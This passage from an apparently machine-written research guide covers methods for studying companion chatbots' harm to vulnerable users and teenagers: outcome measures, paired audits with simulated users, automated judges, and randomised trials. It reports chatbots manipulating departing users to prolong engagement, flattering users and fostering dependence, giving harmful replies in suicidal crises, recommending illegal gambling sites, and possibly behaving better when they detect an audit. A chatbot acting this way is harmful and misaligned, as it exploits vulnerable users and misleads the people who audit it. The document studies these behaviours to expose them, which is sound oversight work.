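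General measures can record benefits too. A harm checklist has a minimum score of zero, so a teenager who has become much less lonely gets the same score as one whose life hasn't changed. Browne and colleagues point out that most heavily involved gamblers experience some benefit as well as some harm. The same is likely true of chatbot users. If a chatbot causes 100 users to lose an hour of sleep a week and relieves another 100 of severe loneliness, a study that counts only harms will make it look entirely bad.

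Each general outcome has its own blind spot:

- **Loneliness and social contact.** A chatbot might make people feel less lonely while they see their friends less. Researchers need to measure both.
- **Sleep.** People misremember how long they slept last month. A daily diary is better, and a wrist sensor can check it.
- **School.** Marks may rise because the chatbot is writing the homework. Attendance is harder to inflate, though it may take months to change.
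- **Spending.** The sum matters less than what the user can afford, as the reanalysis of loot box spending showed. Teenagers may also be using a parent's card.
- **Crisis events.** Suicide attempts and hospital admissions matter most but are rare. If none occurs among 300 users, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

### A set of outcomes for a study of teenagers

Suppose researchers recruit people aged 13 to 17 and randomly assign them to use a companion chatbot, the same chatbot without messages pleading with users to stay, or no companion chatbot. They could measure the following outcomes.

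| Role | Outcome | How to measure it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Mental wellbeing | Short Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale | Start and weeks 4, 12 and 26 |
| Secondary | Sleep on school nights | Seven-day diary, with wrist sensors for some participants | Start and weeks 4, 12 and 26 |
| Secondary | Loneliness | Short form of the UCLA Loneliness Scale | Start and weeks 4, 12 and 26 |
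| Secondary | Time with friends in person | Seven-day diary | Start and weeks 4, 12 and 26 |
| Secondary | Impaired control | Four questions about failing to cut down, lost interests, lost sleep and neglected tasks | Weeks 4, 12 and 26, chatbot groups only |

Wellbeing is the best primary outcome because all three groups can report it and it can improve or worsen. The wellbeing scale has seven questions about the past two weeks, on topics such as feeling useful, thinking clearly and feeling close to other people. Researchers have used it widely with teenagers, and the Gambling Commission used it to check that its new harm questions measured something the PGSI did not. To calculate the differential effect, researchers would reverse the scores so that higher numbers meant more harm.

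Its main weakness is that a modest effect of the chatbot could be hard to detect, because exams, family rows and the weather also affect wellbeing. The researchers should also report how many teenagers in each group declined sharply, since an average can hide a few who became much worse. They should define a sharp decline before the study begins.

The secondary outcomes help explain a change in wellbeing. If wellbeing and sleep both fall, late-night use is a plausible cause. If loneliness falls but users spend less time with friends, the chatbot may be replacing those friends. The four questions about impaired control come from the longer problematic-use scale, without the ones an enthusiast would endorse. Nobody has validated this short version, so it shouldn't be the primary outcome. Logs of hours, late-night messages and spending would help interpret the results, but the study shouldn't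 count them as harms in themselves.

Staff should also record the following safety events throughout the study:

- self-harm, a suicide attempt or new suicidal thoughts
- emergency or hospital treatment for a mental health problem
- running away, or missing a week of school without another explanation
- sexual messages from the chatbot, or encouragement of self-harm, violence or disordered eating
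- spending above a limit set in advance, or using somebody's card without permission

Researchers should record events in every group, even events that seem unrelated to the chatbot, because staff who know which group a teenager is in may blame the chatbot too readily. A clinician should respond to urgent events on the same day. Teenagers may withhold answers that their parents could read, so they should answer in private, but they need to know beforehand which answers would lead the researchers to contact an adult.

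The first measurements must come before anyone receives a chatbot. Measurements at week 4 would catch early problems while the chatbot was still a novelty. Those at week 12 should provide the main result, since early benefits can fade by the third month, as they did in one study cited by the Virginia commission. Measurements at week 26 would show whether changes last or appear late. Habits can change considerably in six months. In the Lloyds data, Muggleton and colleagues found that 6.9% of the heaviest gamblers had not been gambling six months earlier. All three groups should answer in the same weeks of the school term, because holidays and exams change teenagers' sleep and mood with or without a chatbot.

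## Testing a chatbot with simulated vulnerable users

A trial like this would take six months and expose real teenagers to a chatbot that might be bad for them. An audit with simulated users takes days or weeks and puts nobody at risk. The auditor pretends to be a lonely or troubled person, or has a language model do so, and records how the chatbot responds. An audit shows how a chatbot behaves but not whether it harms users, because no real user takes part.

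### Why a random sample can miss the problem

Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are vulnerable, the same share as in the training experiment with gullible simulated users. The chatbot gives them a harmful reply in 60% of their conversations, compared with 1% for everyone else. The overall rate is:

(0.02 × 60%) + (0.98 × 1%) = 2.18%

A chatbot that treated everybody alike could have the same overall rate.

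A random sample of users may not include any vulnerable ones. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the chance that a random sample of n users includes none of them is 0.98ⁿ. A reviewer therefore needs 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one vulnerable person, and about 2,500 to expect 50.

An auditor who simulates users can create 100 vulnerable ones and 100 others. Harmful replies would then appear in about 60 conversations with the vulnerable users and one with the others. Detecting smaller differences requires more conversations. An auditor would need roughly 1,900 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 6% and 4%. Running that many is feasible when a language model plays the user.

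### Running a paired audit

A paired audit holds a conversation fixed, changes only the signs of vulnerability, and compares the replies. It has six steps:

1. Write several dozen user profiles with everyday details, such as a job, a hobby and a style of typing.
2. Copy each profile and change only the cue, which is the detail that suggests vulnerability.
3. Give each copy its own new account and run the two at the same time, so that any update to the chatbot affects both.
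4. Hold long conversations and return on other days, with the chatbot's memory switched on.
5. Have judges score the replies without knowing which copy received them.
6. Compare the two copies of each profile, then add up the results across all the profiles.

The cues can be short remarks:

| Vulnerability | Copy with the cue | Copy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | "I've got double maths tomorrow" | "I've got two client meetings tomorrow" |
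| Loneliness | "Nobody's rung me since Easter" | "My sister rang me last night" |
| Gambling problem | "I lost the rent on the football again" | "I lost a fiver on the football again" |

The two remarks should be about equally long and personal. It also helps to run a third copy that mentions something irrelevant, such as a new kettle. If the lonely copy gets more pleas to stay than the sociable one, comparing both with the third shows whether the chatbot is pressuring the lonely user more than usual or the sociable user less.

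Real people seldom describe their troubles as neatly as they are written in a simulated user's profile. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, asked 100 regular chatbot users per topic to rank 14 facts about themselves by how likely they would be to mention each one when seeking advice. An auditor can use a ranking like this to keep simulated users from giving cues that almost no real person would give.

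Chatbots' replies vary by chance, so the auditor should repeat each pair several times and also run some pairs of identical copies. If two identical lonely users are treated differently in 10% of pairs, then finding the same rate in pairs of lonely and sociable users is little evidence that loneliness matters. In the example above, about 59 of 100 pairs would have a harmful reply only for the vulnerable copy, and probably none only for the other copy. If the cue made no difference, these mismatches would be split about evenly between the two copies.

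### Long conversations and memory

Once the two copies of the simulated user receive different replies, they will say different things, and by the tenth message they may be having unrelated conversations. An auditor can prevent this by scripting the user's messages in advance, but a scripted user ignores whatever the chatbot says. A language model playing the user can respond more naturally, but a difference at message 15 may then stem from a chance difference in the reply at message 2. It is best to use both methods, and to have more confidence in differences that appear with both.

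An auditor can also branch a conversation by copying it up to a point and changing one message. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, looked for the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern. When they made the user's preceding message calmer and had the chatbot answer again, the new reply was less concerning. Replacing the chatbot's reply with a safer one also made its later replies safer for at least five more turns.

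In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) kept the user's current message the same and varied what the user had disclosed earlier. The four models they tested responded differently depending on this history, particularly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. The differences depended more on how much the user had confided overall than on any one vulnerable moment. Most were smaller but still detectable after four turns of lighter conversation. An auditor who mentions loneliness once, in the last message, may therefore see different behaviour from what a user would see after confiding for an hour.

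To test a chatbot's memory, the auditor gives the cue on the first visit and never mentions it again. If the service still treats the two copies differently a week later, it has probably stored the cue or something derived from it. Repeating the test with memory switched off helps confirm this. The auditor should record notifications and special offers as well as replies. Some visits should end with an attempt to say goodbye, because pressure to stay at that point, the subject of *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), won't appear if the conversation simply stops.

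### Scoring the replies

An audit can produce thousands of replies, so a language model usually scores them. The scoring model needs a list of behaviours to look for, and existing benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts with scoring rules) are a good source. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) has 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulative reply, including trying to retain the user. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) uses 368 prompts to test whether chatbots reinforce a user's sense of companionship or maintain boundaries. All four models tested reinforced companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries.

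*CoMPASS* (2026) uses 12-turn conversations in which a language model plays a user trying to form a one-sided emotional bond with the chatbot. It ran 800 of these conversations across eight models and scored each turn for how far the chatbot accepted or resisted the attempt. Its scoring categories are more useful for a paired audit than its prompts, because benchmarks can miss bad treatment of a small group, as they did in the training experiment.

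Judges shouldn't know which copy of the simulated user received a reply, because they may look harder for faults in replies to vulnerable people. But a judge who knows nothing about the user can overrate the safety of advice. Kempermann and colleagues had an automated judge rate health and financial advice from three chatbots, with and without a description of the person asking. For highly vulnerable people, the average rating fell from 5 out of 7 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the judge had the description. Nobody had checked this judge against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A drop is plausible, though, because advice to put spare savings into shares is reasonable for many people but reckless for someone about to lose their home.

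An auditor can avoid both mistakes by showing the judge the two replies in random order, with the vulnerable person's profile attached to each. The judge rates how safe each reply would be for that person, without knowing which one the person received. If the chatbot adapts sensibly, its reply to the vulnerable copy should score higher than its reply to the other. A separate score, made without any profile, can record simpler matters, such as whether the chatbot asked the user to stay.

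People also need to check the judge's work. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their automated judge with 27 clinicians on 488 ratings of individual replies. The judge's scores correlated at 0.49 with a clinician's, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. The judge agreed with a clinician about as well as another clinician did, but clinicians often disagreed about what was concerning.

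A paired audit can still reveal a difference with a fairly inaccurate judge if the judge's error rates are the same for both copies. Suppose the judge misses 20% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. True rates of 60% and 1% would be measured as 50% and about 6%, which is still a large difference. In a random sample of users, the same judge would give an overall rate of 6.6% instead of 2.18%, and about three-quarters of its flags would be false alarms.

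### What recent audits found

None of the recent large published audits follows this whole procedure. The study by Weilnhammer and colleagues comes closest, because it included healthy users for comparison. A language model simulated people with one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, who wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Across 810 conversations with nine chatbots, replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder. They also tended to become more concerning as conversations went on. Healthy adults who wanted the same six things received less concerning replies.

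This is good evidence that chatbots do worse with vulnerable users, but it doesn't cleanly measure unequal treatment. The simulated users wrote their own messages, so a user with mania probably gave the chatbot more opportunities to go wrong than a healthy one did. A stricter test would change one remark and keep the rest of the conversation the same. The models are also old now, and newer versions were generally safer, except for xAI's Grok.

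*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared platforms instead of users. The researchers, mainly at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, had a language model play six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. Each of the 960 conversations ran for 20 turns on the public version of a chatbot. An automated judge flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as playing down the danger or taking the place of professional care.

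| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

A chatbot could recognise a crisis and still respond harmfully. Grok recognised the danger in 85% of conversations, yet its replies were about as harmful as those of the companion apps. From the thinking stage of a crisis to the planning stage, the share of conversations with five or more flags fell from 23.3% to 10.0% for GPT-5.5 but rose from 65% to 100% for Grok. Some of these changes may have occurred because the judge might find explicit danger easier to score.

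The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour, but the validation did not check how accurately the judge model applied them. The judge, GPT-5.4, may have favoured GPT-5.5 because the same company makes both, but that can't explain why Claude did even better. Every simulated user was suicidal, so the study shows which chatbots handle a crisis badly, but not whether any of them treats vulnerable people worse than other users.

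OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media for families, had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts that summer and reran the same prompts after the launch. Its researchers used more than 4,000 prompts in all and rated the product an "unacceptable risk".

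The results were mixed. For prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies before the launch and 23% afterwards, and referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58% (Fowler, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, 2026). But it refused sexual role-play and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The institute's director also told NPR that answers in a crisis were generally shorter and had better substance (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

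OpenAI disputes the test's finding on parental alerts. The testers received no alerts from new accounts, even after an hour's conversation about self-harm. OpenAI told the Associated Press that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls became active (ABC News, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026). The institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than the activation period and still produced no alerts. This dispute doesn't affect the hotline figures, but OpenAI may have changed ChatGPT in other ways during the same weeks, which is a more serious problem for those figures. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would help separate the effect of the teen mode from that of other changes.

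The testers also ran something close to a cue test, sending about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults and mentioning things like puberty and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched the accounts to teen mode, even after testers repeatedly said they were 13 and a reply acknowledged it. A chatbot can evidently pick up a cue in conversation while the system that controls its protections fails to act on it, so an auditor has to test both the replies and the protections.

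In March 2026, reporters from The Guardian and Investigate Europe tested chatbots on gambling. For the British part, they gave Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Gemini six prompts about unlicensed casinos. All five recommended illegal operators (eWeek, *AI Chatbots Point Users to Illegal Gambling Sites, Investigation Finds*), and only two told users where to get help if they were worried about their gambling (CARE, *AI chatbots point vulnerable users to illegal online gambling*, 2026). A wider test covered seven chatbots in ten European countries. Three-quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed sites, and Claude was the most likely to avoid naming any (Peigné and Portocarrero, *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites*, 2026).

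The reporters asked for casinos outright, and some of their questions implied that the person had used an official scheme to block themselves from gambling. The test is good evidence of weak safeguards, but it can't show that chatbots single out problem gamblers, because it included no matching user without a gambling problem. In a paired version, testers would ask an ordinary question about an evening's entertainment, with and without an earlier remark about gambling debts, and count how often the chatbot suggested betting.

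### Real conversations as a check

*When Chatbots Accommodate* audited conversations with real users instead of simulated ones. The researchers sorted users' messages and chatbots' replies into types, then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 was more likely to give advice than Character.AI or Replika, and Replika mostly asked questions. These differences may partly reflect the users, since volunteers donated the Character.AI and Replika conversations, while the GPT-4.1 ones came from a four-week study of 110 people.

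Over the four-week study, the probability that GPT-4.1 would ask a follow-up question when people expressed inner distress fell by about eight percentage points a week. The model increasingly set boundaries or referred people elsewhere. A one-day audit would miss these changes. People with higher depression, anxiety and loneliness scores also got fewer follow-up questions about distressing events, though this comparison was exploratory.

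Auditors disagree about whether fewer follow-up questions are a bad thing. *When Chatbots Accommodate* treats the decline as disengagement from people in distress, while other auditors see the same questions as a way to keep people talking. According to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Common Sense found that the teen version had largely dropped follow-up questions but kept other language inviting users to stay. Auditors should therefore record the purpose of each question. "Are you safe right now?" and "Want to hear a secret before you go?" both prolong a conversation, but only the first is likely to help the user.

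### How audits go wrong

Language models don't imitate distressed people well without careful instructions. In early versions of *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health test, simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers then instructed the simulated users to write in character and to leave if the chatbot had nothing more to offer. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration. Engagement tests need simulated users who can get bored or annoyed, because otherwise they can't measure whether a chatbot makes it hard to leave.

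Clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues judged only 1% of the exchanges clearly artificial, but a plausible message doesn't show that a real person would have reacted the same way. Kirk and colleagues found that simulated users are poor at predicting which chatbot a particular person will prefer. Weilnhammer and colleagues also instructed their simulated users to provoke unsafe replies, so the study's scores show how chatbots behave under pressure. Real users may encounter the same behaviour at quite different rates.

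If an audit finds no difference, that result applies only to the cues the audit used. If Weilnhammer and colleagues had simulated only people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, most of the chatbots would have looked much safer. A service might also respond to signals outside the text, such as late-night use or a run of small purchases. Auditors can find cues they hadn't thought of by reading conversations that vulnerable people have agreed to share. They should also include some older accounts, because the few parental alerts that Common Sense's testers received came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

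Automated judges are better at detecting blatant harm than subtle steering. The judge used by Weilnhammer and colleagues almost perfectly separated conversations chosen as clear examples of high and low risk, but that is much easier than rating single replies. The judge in *When Chatbots Accommodate* found only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot set a boundary, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere. A judge that rates one reply at a time may also fail to flag "stay a bit longer", even if the chatbot writes it 20 times a night. Auditors should give judges whole conversations, and plant known examples of subtle steering among the transcripts to measure how many the judge detects.

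A chatbot may also behave better because it detects a test. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no conversation in which a chatbot said it was being audited, but a chatbot could notice without saying so, and newer models may be better at noticing. The tested system may also differ from the one people use. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested the models through developers' interfaces, without the instructions, filters and stored memories that the companies' apps may add. Auditors should use the public app on ordinary accounts, send messages at a human pace, and compare the results with real conversations on the same subjects.

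Chatbots change faster than researchers can publish. Liao and colleagues tested the versions available between May and July 2026, and companies update companion apps without announcing version numbers. OpenAI also switched on its teen features gradually, so two testers could have had different features on the same day. Running both copies of a profile at once keeps the comparison fair, but the result may be out of date within weeks. An auditor can rerun a small set of pairs every week and repeat the full audit when the results shift. Keeping the set secret prevents the company from tuning the chatbot to it.

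## Running randomised trials with real users

Even an up-to-date audit shows only what a chatbot writes. To measure how its replies affect people, researchers have to randomly assign real users to different versions and compare how they fare. Trials since 2025 have shown that fairly small changes in a chatbot's behaviour can keep people talking or make them more attached to it. The evidence of lasting harm is weaker, and the trials were too small to show much about the most vulnerable users.

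### What researchers can randomise

| What researchers assign | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One message | The chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Does this wording keep people talking? |
| A feature | Memory of earlier conversations | Does this feature change how people feel or behave? |
| A whole system | A warm or a businesslike chatbot | Would people be better off with a different design? |
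| Access | Two weeks without AI assistants | Are people better off with chatbots or without them? |

A company can learn exactly what to change by running a trial of one message, but a single message seldom does anyone measurable harm. Withdrawing the whole chatbot might make a large difference to someone's life, but the company wouldn't learn which part of the product was responsible.

### Messages that discourage people from leaving

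Companion apps often plead with users who say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues tested whether the pleading works. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations.

The team then audited six popular apps. In 200 conversations with each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages and then said goodbye. PolyBuzz answered the goodbye manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app, never did so. The widely cited average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

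To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a prewritten goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After that, they could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Average time spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
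| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Claims to need the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

These averages imply that the hint increased messages nearly 16-fold, slightly more than the 14-fold increase the paper reports. Both multiples make the effect sound larger than it was, because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral farewell. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds. People also practically had to answer it to find out what the one more thing was.

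People stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while some of the other replies made people angry enough to argue. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15.

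In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined using the app. The needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using it, but the hint did not. The hint, which had kept people longest, therefore seemed least likely to drive them away, and a company running A/B tests would tend to keep it.

The experiments show that a provider can increase engagement by obstructing users who try to say goodbye, but not that anyone ends up worse off. De Freitas and colleagues measured no lasting outcomes, included no adolescents and did not compare vulnerable people with others. Losing a minute and a half once is trivial, but going through the same thing at 1am every night may not be for a lonely person.

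### The four-week OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked). Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

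The differences between the assigned groups were small. People using either voice finished 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people using text, on a scale from 1 to 4. They were also 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5. People given personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own, but slightly less dependent.

Even these are not clean randomised comparisons, because the researchers adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, which the assigned version also affected. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. If the expressive voice harmed people only by keeping them talking for longer, comparing people with equal usage would hide all of the harm. A trial of engagement optimisation should report the unadjusted comparison first.

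The result about heavy use is even weaker evidence. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and were more dependent, even after adjusting for how they started. But participants chose how much to use it, so confounding is possible. For example, a break-up in the second week could cause both the heavy use and the loneliness, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't correct for that.

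Loneliness also fell very slightly across the whole trial, as did time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they couldn't rule out holidays or the season as the cause. This also weakens their findings on vulnerable people. Participants with a strong tendency to become attached to others ended up lonelier, but they might have done so without a chatbot. Contrary to the usual worry, an exploratory analysis found that people who were already dependent after the first week ended up less dependent with the expressive voice than with text.

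### Warmer, more flattering and more personal chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that varied how strongly a chatbot encouraged friendship with its users. The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal calculations that can be made stronger or weaker. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, from cold to very warm, for short conversations every weekday over four weeks.

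At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was 4 points. Yet over the month, users of the warm versions felt about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, and they finished more inclined to seek AI companionship. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects. A one-day test would have favoured the warm versions because of an appeal that mostly wore off, and would have missed the growing attachment.

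Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimate was 0.00 SD, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.05, which is good evidence that warmth did little to help or harm the average person over a month. It doesn't rule out harm to a small minority, because a decline of 0.6 SD in 5% of users would have moved the average by only 0.03 SD.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person developed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. This is a reason to study dependence more closely, but the pattern is based on changes in people's ratings and is not a diagnosis.

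Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found some evidence of harm outside the chat. For three weeks, 1,364 American adults discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. Users of the flattering chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 SD), though they spent as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 55% of 500 people who tried all three styles preferred the flattering one.

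The main effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties. This was one of the few planned tests of vulnerability in any of these trials, and the result counts against the idea that flattery mainly affects isolated people. However, the test was run on the primary outcomes, which did not include satisfaction with social life.

Personalisation has had little effect so far. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) gave 992 people relationship advice from a chatbot for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user, and some had neither. Feelings of closeness to the chatbot grew equally in all three groups. Five days is a short time for memory to become useful, but the month-long British trial also varied memory and found few effects.

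There is much less evidence on minors. *I am here for you* (2025) compared a friendly, human-like style with one that stressed that the chatbot was a program. Young adolescents trusted the friendly style more and felt closer to it. Those who preferred it tended to report more stress and anxiety and poorer relationships with family and friends. Vulnerable teenagers may therefore be drawn to the riskier design, but their preference doesn't show that it harms them.

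### Giving and withholding access

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a trial in which 2,895 people gave up AI assistants, some for 14 days and some for one. A browser extension blocked the sites. The longer break made people less lonely and more socially active. The trial included only people who had agreed to stop for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to their chatbots.

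In contrast, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a benefit from Flourish, the app that never pleaded with departing users. The trial randomly assigned 486 American college students to either the app or only their college's usual support for six weeks, and loneliness fell faster in those with the app. Flourish encourages people to spend time with others, and it also uses badges and streaks. The two trials' results are compatible if the effect depends on what a chatbot is designed to do, and they suggest that streaks are not harmful in every product.

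What the comparison group does also matters. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did. In another study, texting a chatbot every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen person, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of Replika with three weeks of word games, so that both groups had something to do every day. The researchers also checked four weeks later who was still using the chatbot or playing the games, which is an easy way to find out whether a habit outlasts the study.

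### How many people a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If they split N people equally between two versions, the number they need to detect an average effect of d standard deviations is:

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from 80% power. For an effect of 0.2 SD, N is 784.

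Finding out whether the effect differs between vulnerable users and everyone else is much harder. The researchers have to estimate an effect in each group and subtract one from the other, so the uncertainty in both estimates adds up. If p is the vulnerable share of participants and d is now the differential effect, then:

N = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (d² × p × (1 − p))

| Vulnerable share of participants | Total needed for a 0.2 SD difference | Vulnerable people among them |
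|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40,000 | 800 |
| 5% | 16,505 | 825 |
| 20% | 4,900 | 980 |
| 50% | 3,136 | 1,568 |

Recruiting equal numbers of vulnerable and other users cuts the total from about 16,500 to 3,136, but the trial then needs nearly twice as many vulnerable people. If they make up 5% of users, researchers would have to screen about 31,000 people to find enough of them. This is often worth doing, because a five-minute questionnaire costs far less than six months of follow-up. If researchers only want to know whether vulnerable users are harmed, and not whether they are harmed more than others, they could recruit only 784 people, all of them vulnerable.

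The published trials fall well short of these numbers. The British trial had about 1,600 people in its warm and cold groups combined. If 5% of them were vulnerable, it could reliably have detected a differential effect only if that effect was about 0.64 SD or more. The flattery trial compared about 680 people, enough to detect a differential effect of about 0.43 SD or more between two equal halves of the sample. Adjusting for people's starting scores lets a trial detect smaller effects, sometimes much smaller. Misclassifying people makes effects harder to detect because it shrinks the measured difference, and halving that difference quadruples the number of people needed.

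A large chatbot company could find 16,500 people far more easily, since Chai's engagement tests already used groups of 10,000.

### What goes wrong during a trial

Some participants will leave before the end. About 9% of those who started the British trial left, as did 61% of those who enrolled in the OpenAI and MIT trial. At those rates, a trial that needed 3,136 people at the end would have to enrol about 3,400 or 8,100. Longer studies may lose more. In the survey *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 37% of Character.AI users took part again after about a year.

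Who drops out of a trial can matter more than how many do. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 of 100 lonely users much lonelier, and those 20 stop answering surveys. If researchers analyse only the other 80, the chatbot will look harmless. Results can be skewed even when dropout rates are equal in both groups, because one version may lose bored people while the other loses distressed ones. Researchers should keep surveying people who have stopped using the chatbot, and analyse everyone in the group to which they were first assigned. Fang and colleagues excluded people who skipped three days in a row or sent few messages, so their results describe people who kept using the chatbot regularly.

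None of the trials here with reported results lasted longer than six weeks, and participants used the AI only briefly each day. Those in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged about five minutes a day, whereas American teenagers who used AI on a given day spent about an hour on it. Researchers also paid participants to chat and often chose the topic. Such trials can miss harm that depends on someone losing sleep because they can't stop chatting.

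Testing many subgroups produces more of the false positives that preregistration is meant to prevent. With 20 traits and four outcomes, about four of the 80 tests would look significant by chance. Researchers should name one or two vulnerable groups in advance and test directly whether the effect differs between groups. Effects of 0.25 SD in lonely people and 0.20 SD in others are practically the same, even if the first is significant and the second narrowly misses significance.

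Finally, the chatbot may change during the trial. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this by using a date-stamped version of GPT-4o, and the British team ran its own copy of an open model. Researchers studying a public app need the company to freeze the version or at least tell them about updates. If an update reaches both groups on the same day, the comparison is still fair, but the result then applies to a mixture of two versions. The company should also keep participants' ratings out of its training data, or one group's ratings could change the chatbot the other group uses.

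### Trials with minors

Researchers can't give a 14-year-old a chatbot they believe is harmful just to see what happens, so they can instead recruit teenagers who already use it, or have decided to start, and randomly give some of them a safer alternative. That version might remove the pleading messages, add a prominent button that ends the conversation, or limit use to an hour a day. The other teenagers would keep the product they had chosen. The three-group trial of teenagers outlined earlier should follow this rule, and the group that gets no companion chatbot should agree to wait six months before starting.

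The obvious objection to these trials is that the comparison group stays exposed to the suspected harm. This is defensible only while informed people disagree about whether the feature is harmful. Once they agree that it is, everyone should get the protection. If a company has already decided to introduce a protection but can't do so everywhere at once, it can choose at random who gets it first. Protections can also do harm. A usage limit that cuts off a distressed teenager at 11pm may remove the only comfort they have, so crisis help must stay available after the limit.

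Both the parent and the teenager should agree to take part, and either should be able to withdraw at any time. Requiring a parent's permission excludes teenagers who hide their chatbot use or have trouble at home, and they may be the ones most at risk. An ethics committee may sometimes let older teenagers consent for themselves with an independent adult to advise them. Researchers should pay participants for answering surveys, not for chatting, so that nobody keeps using an upsetting chatbot for the money.

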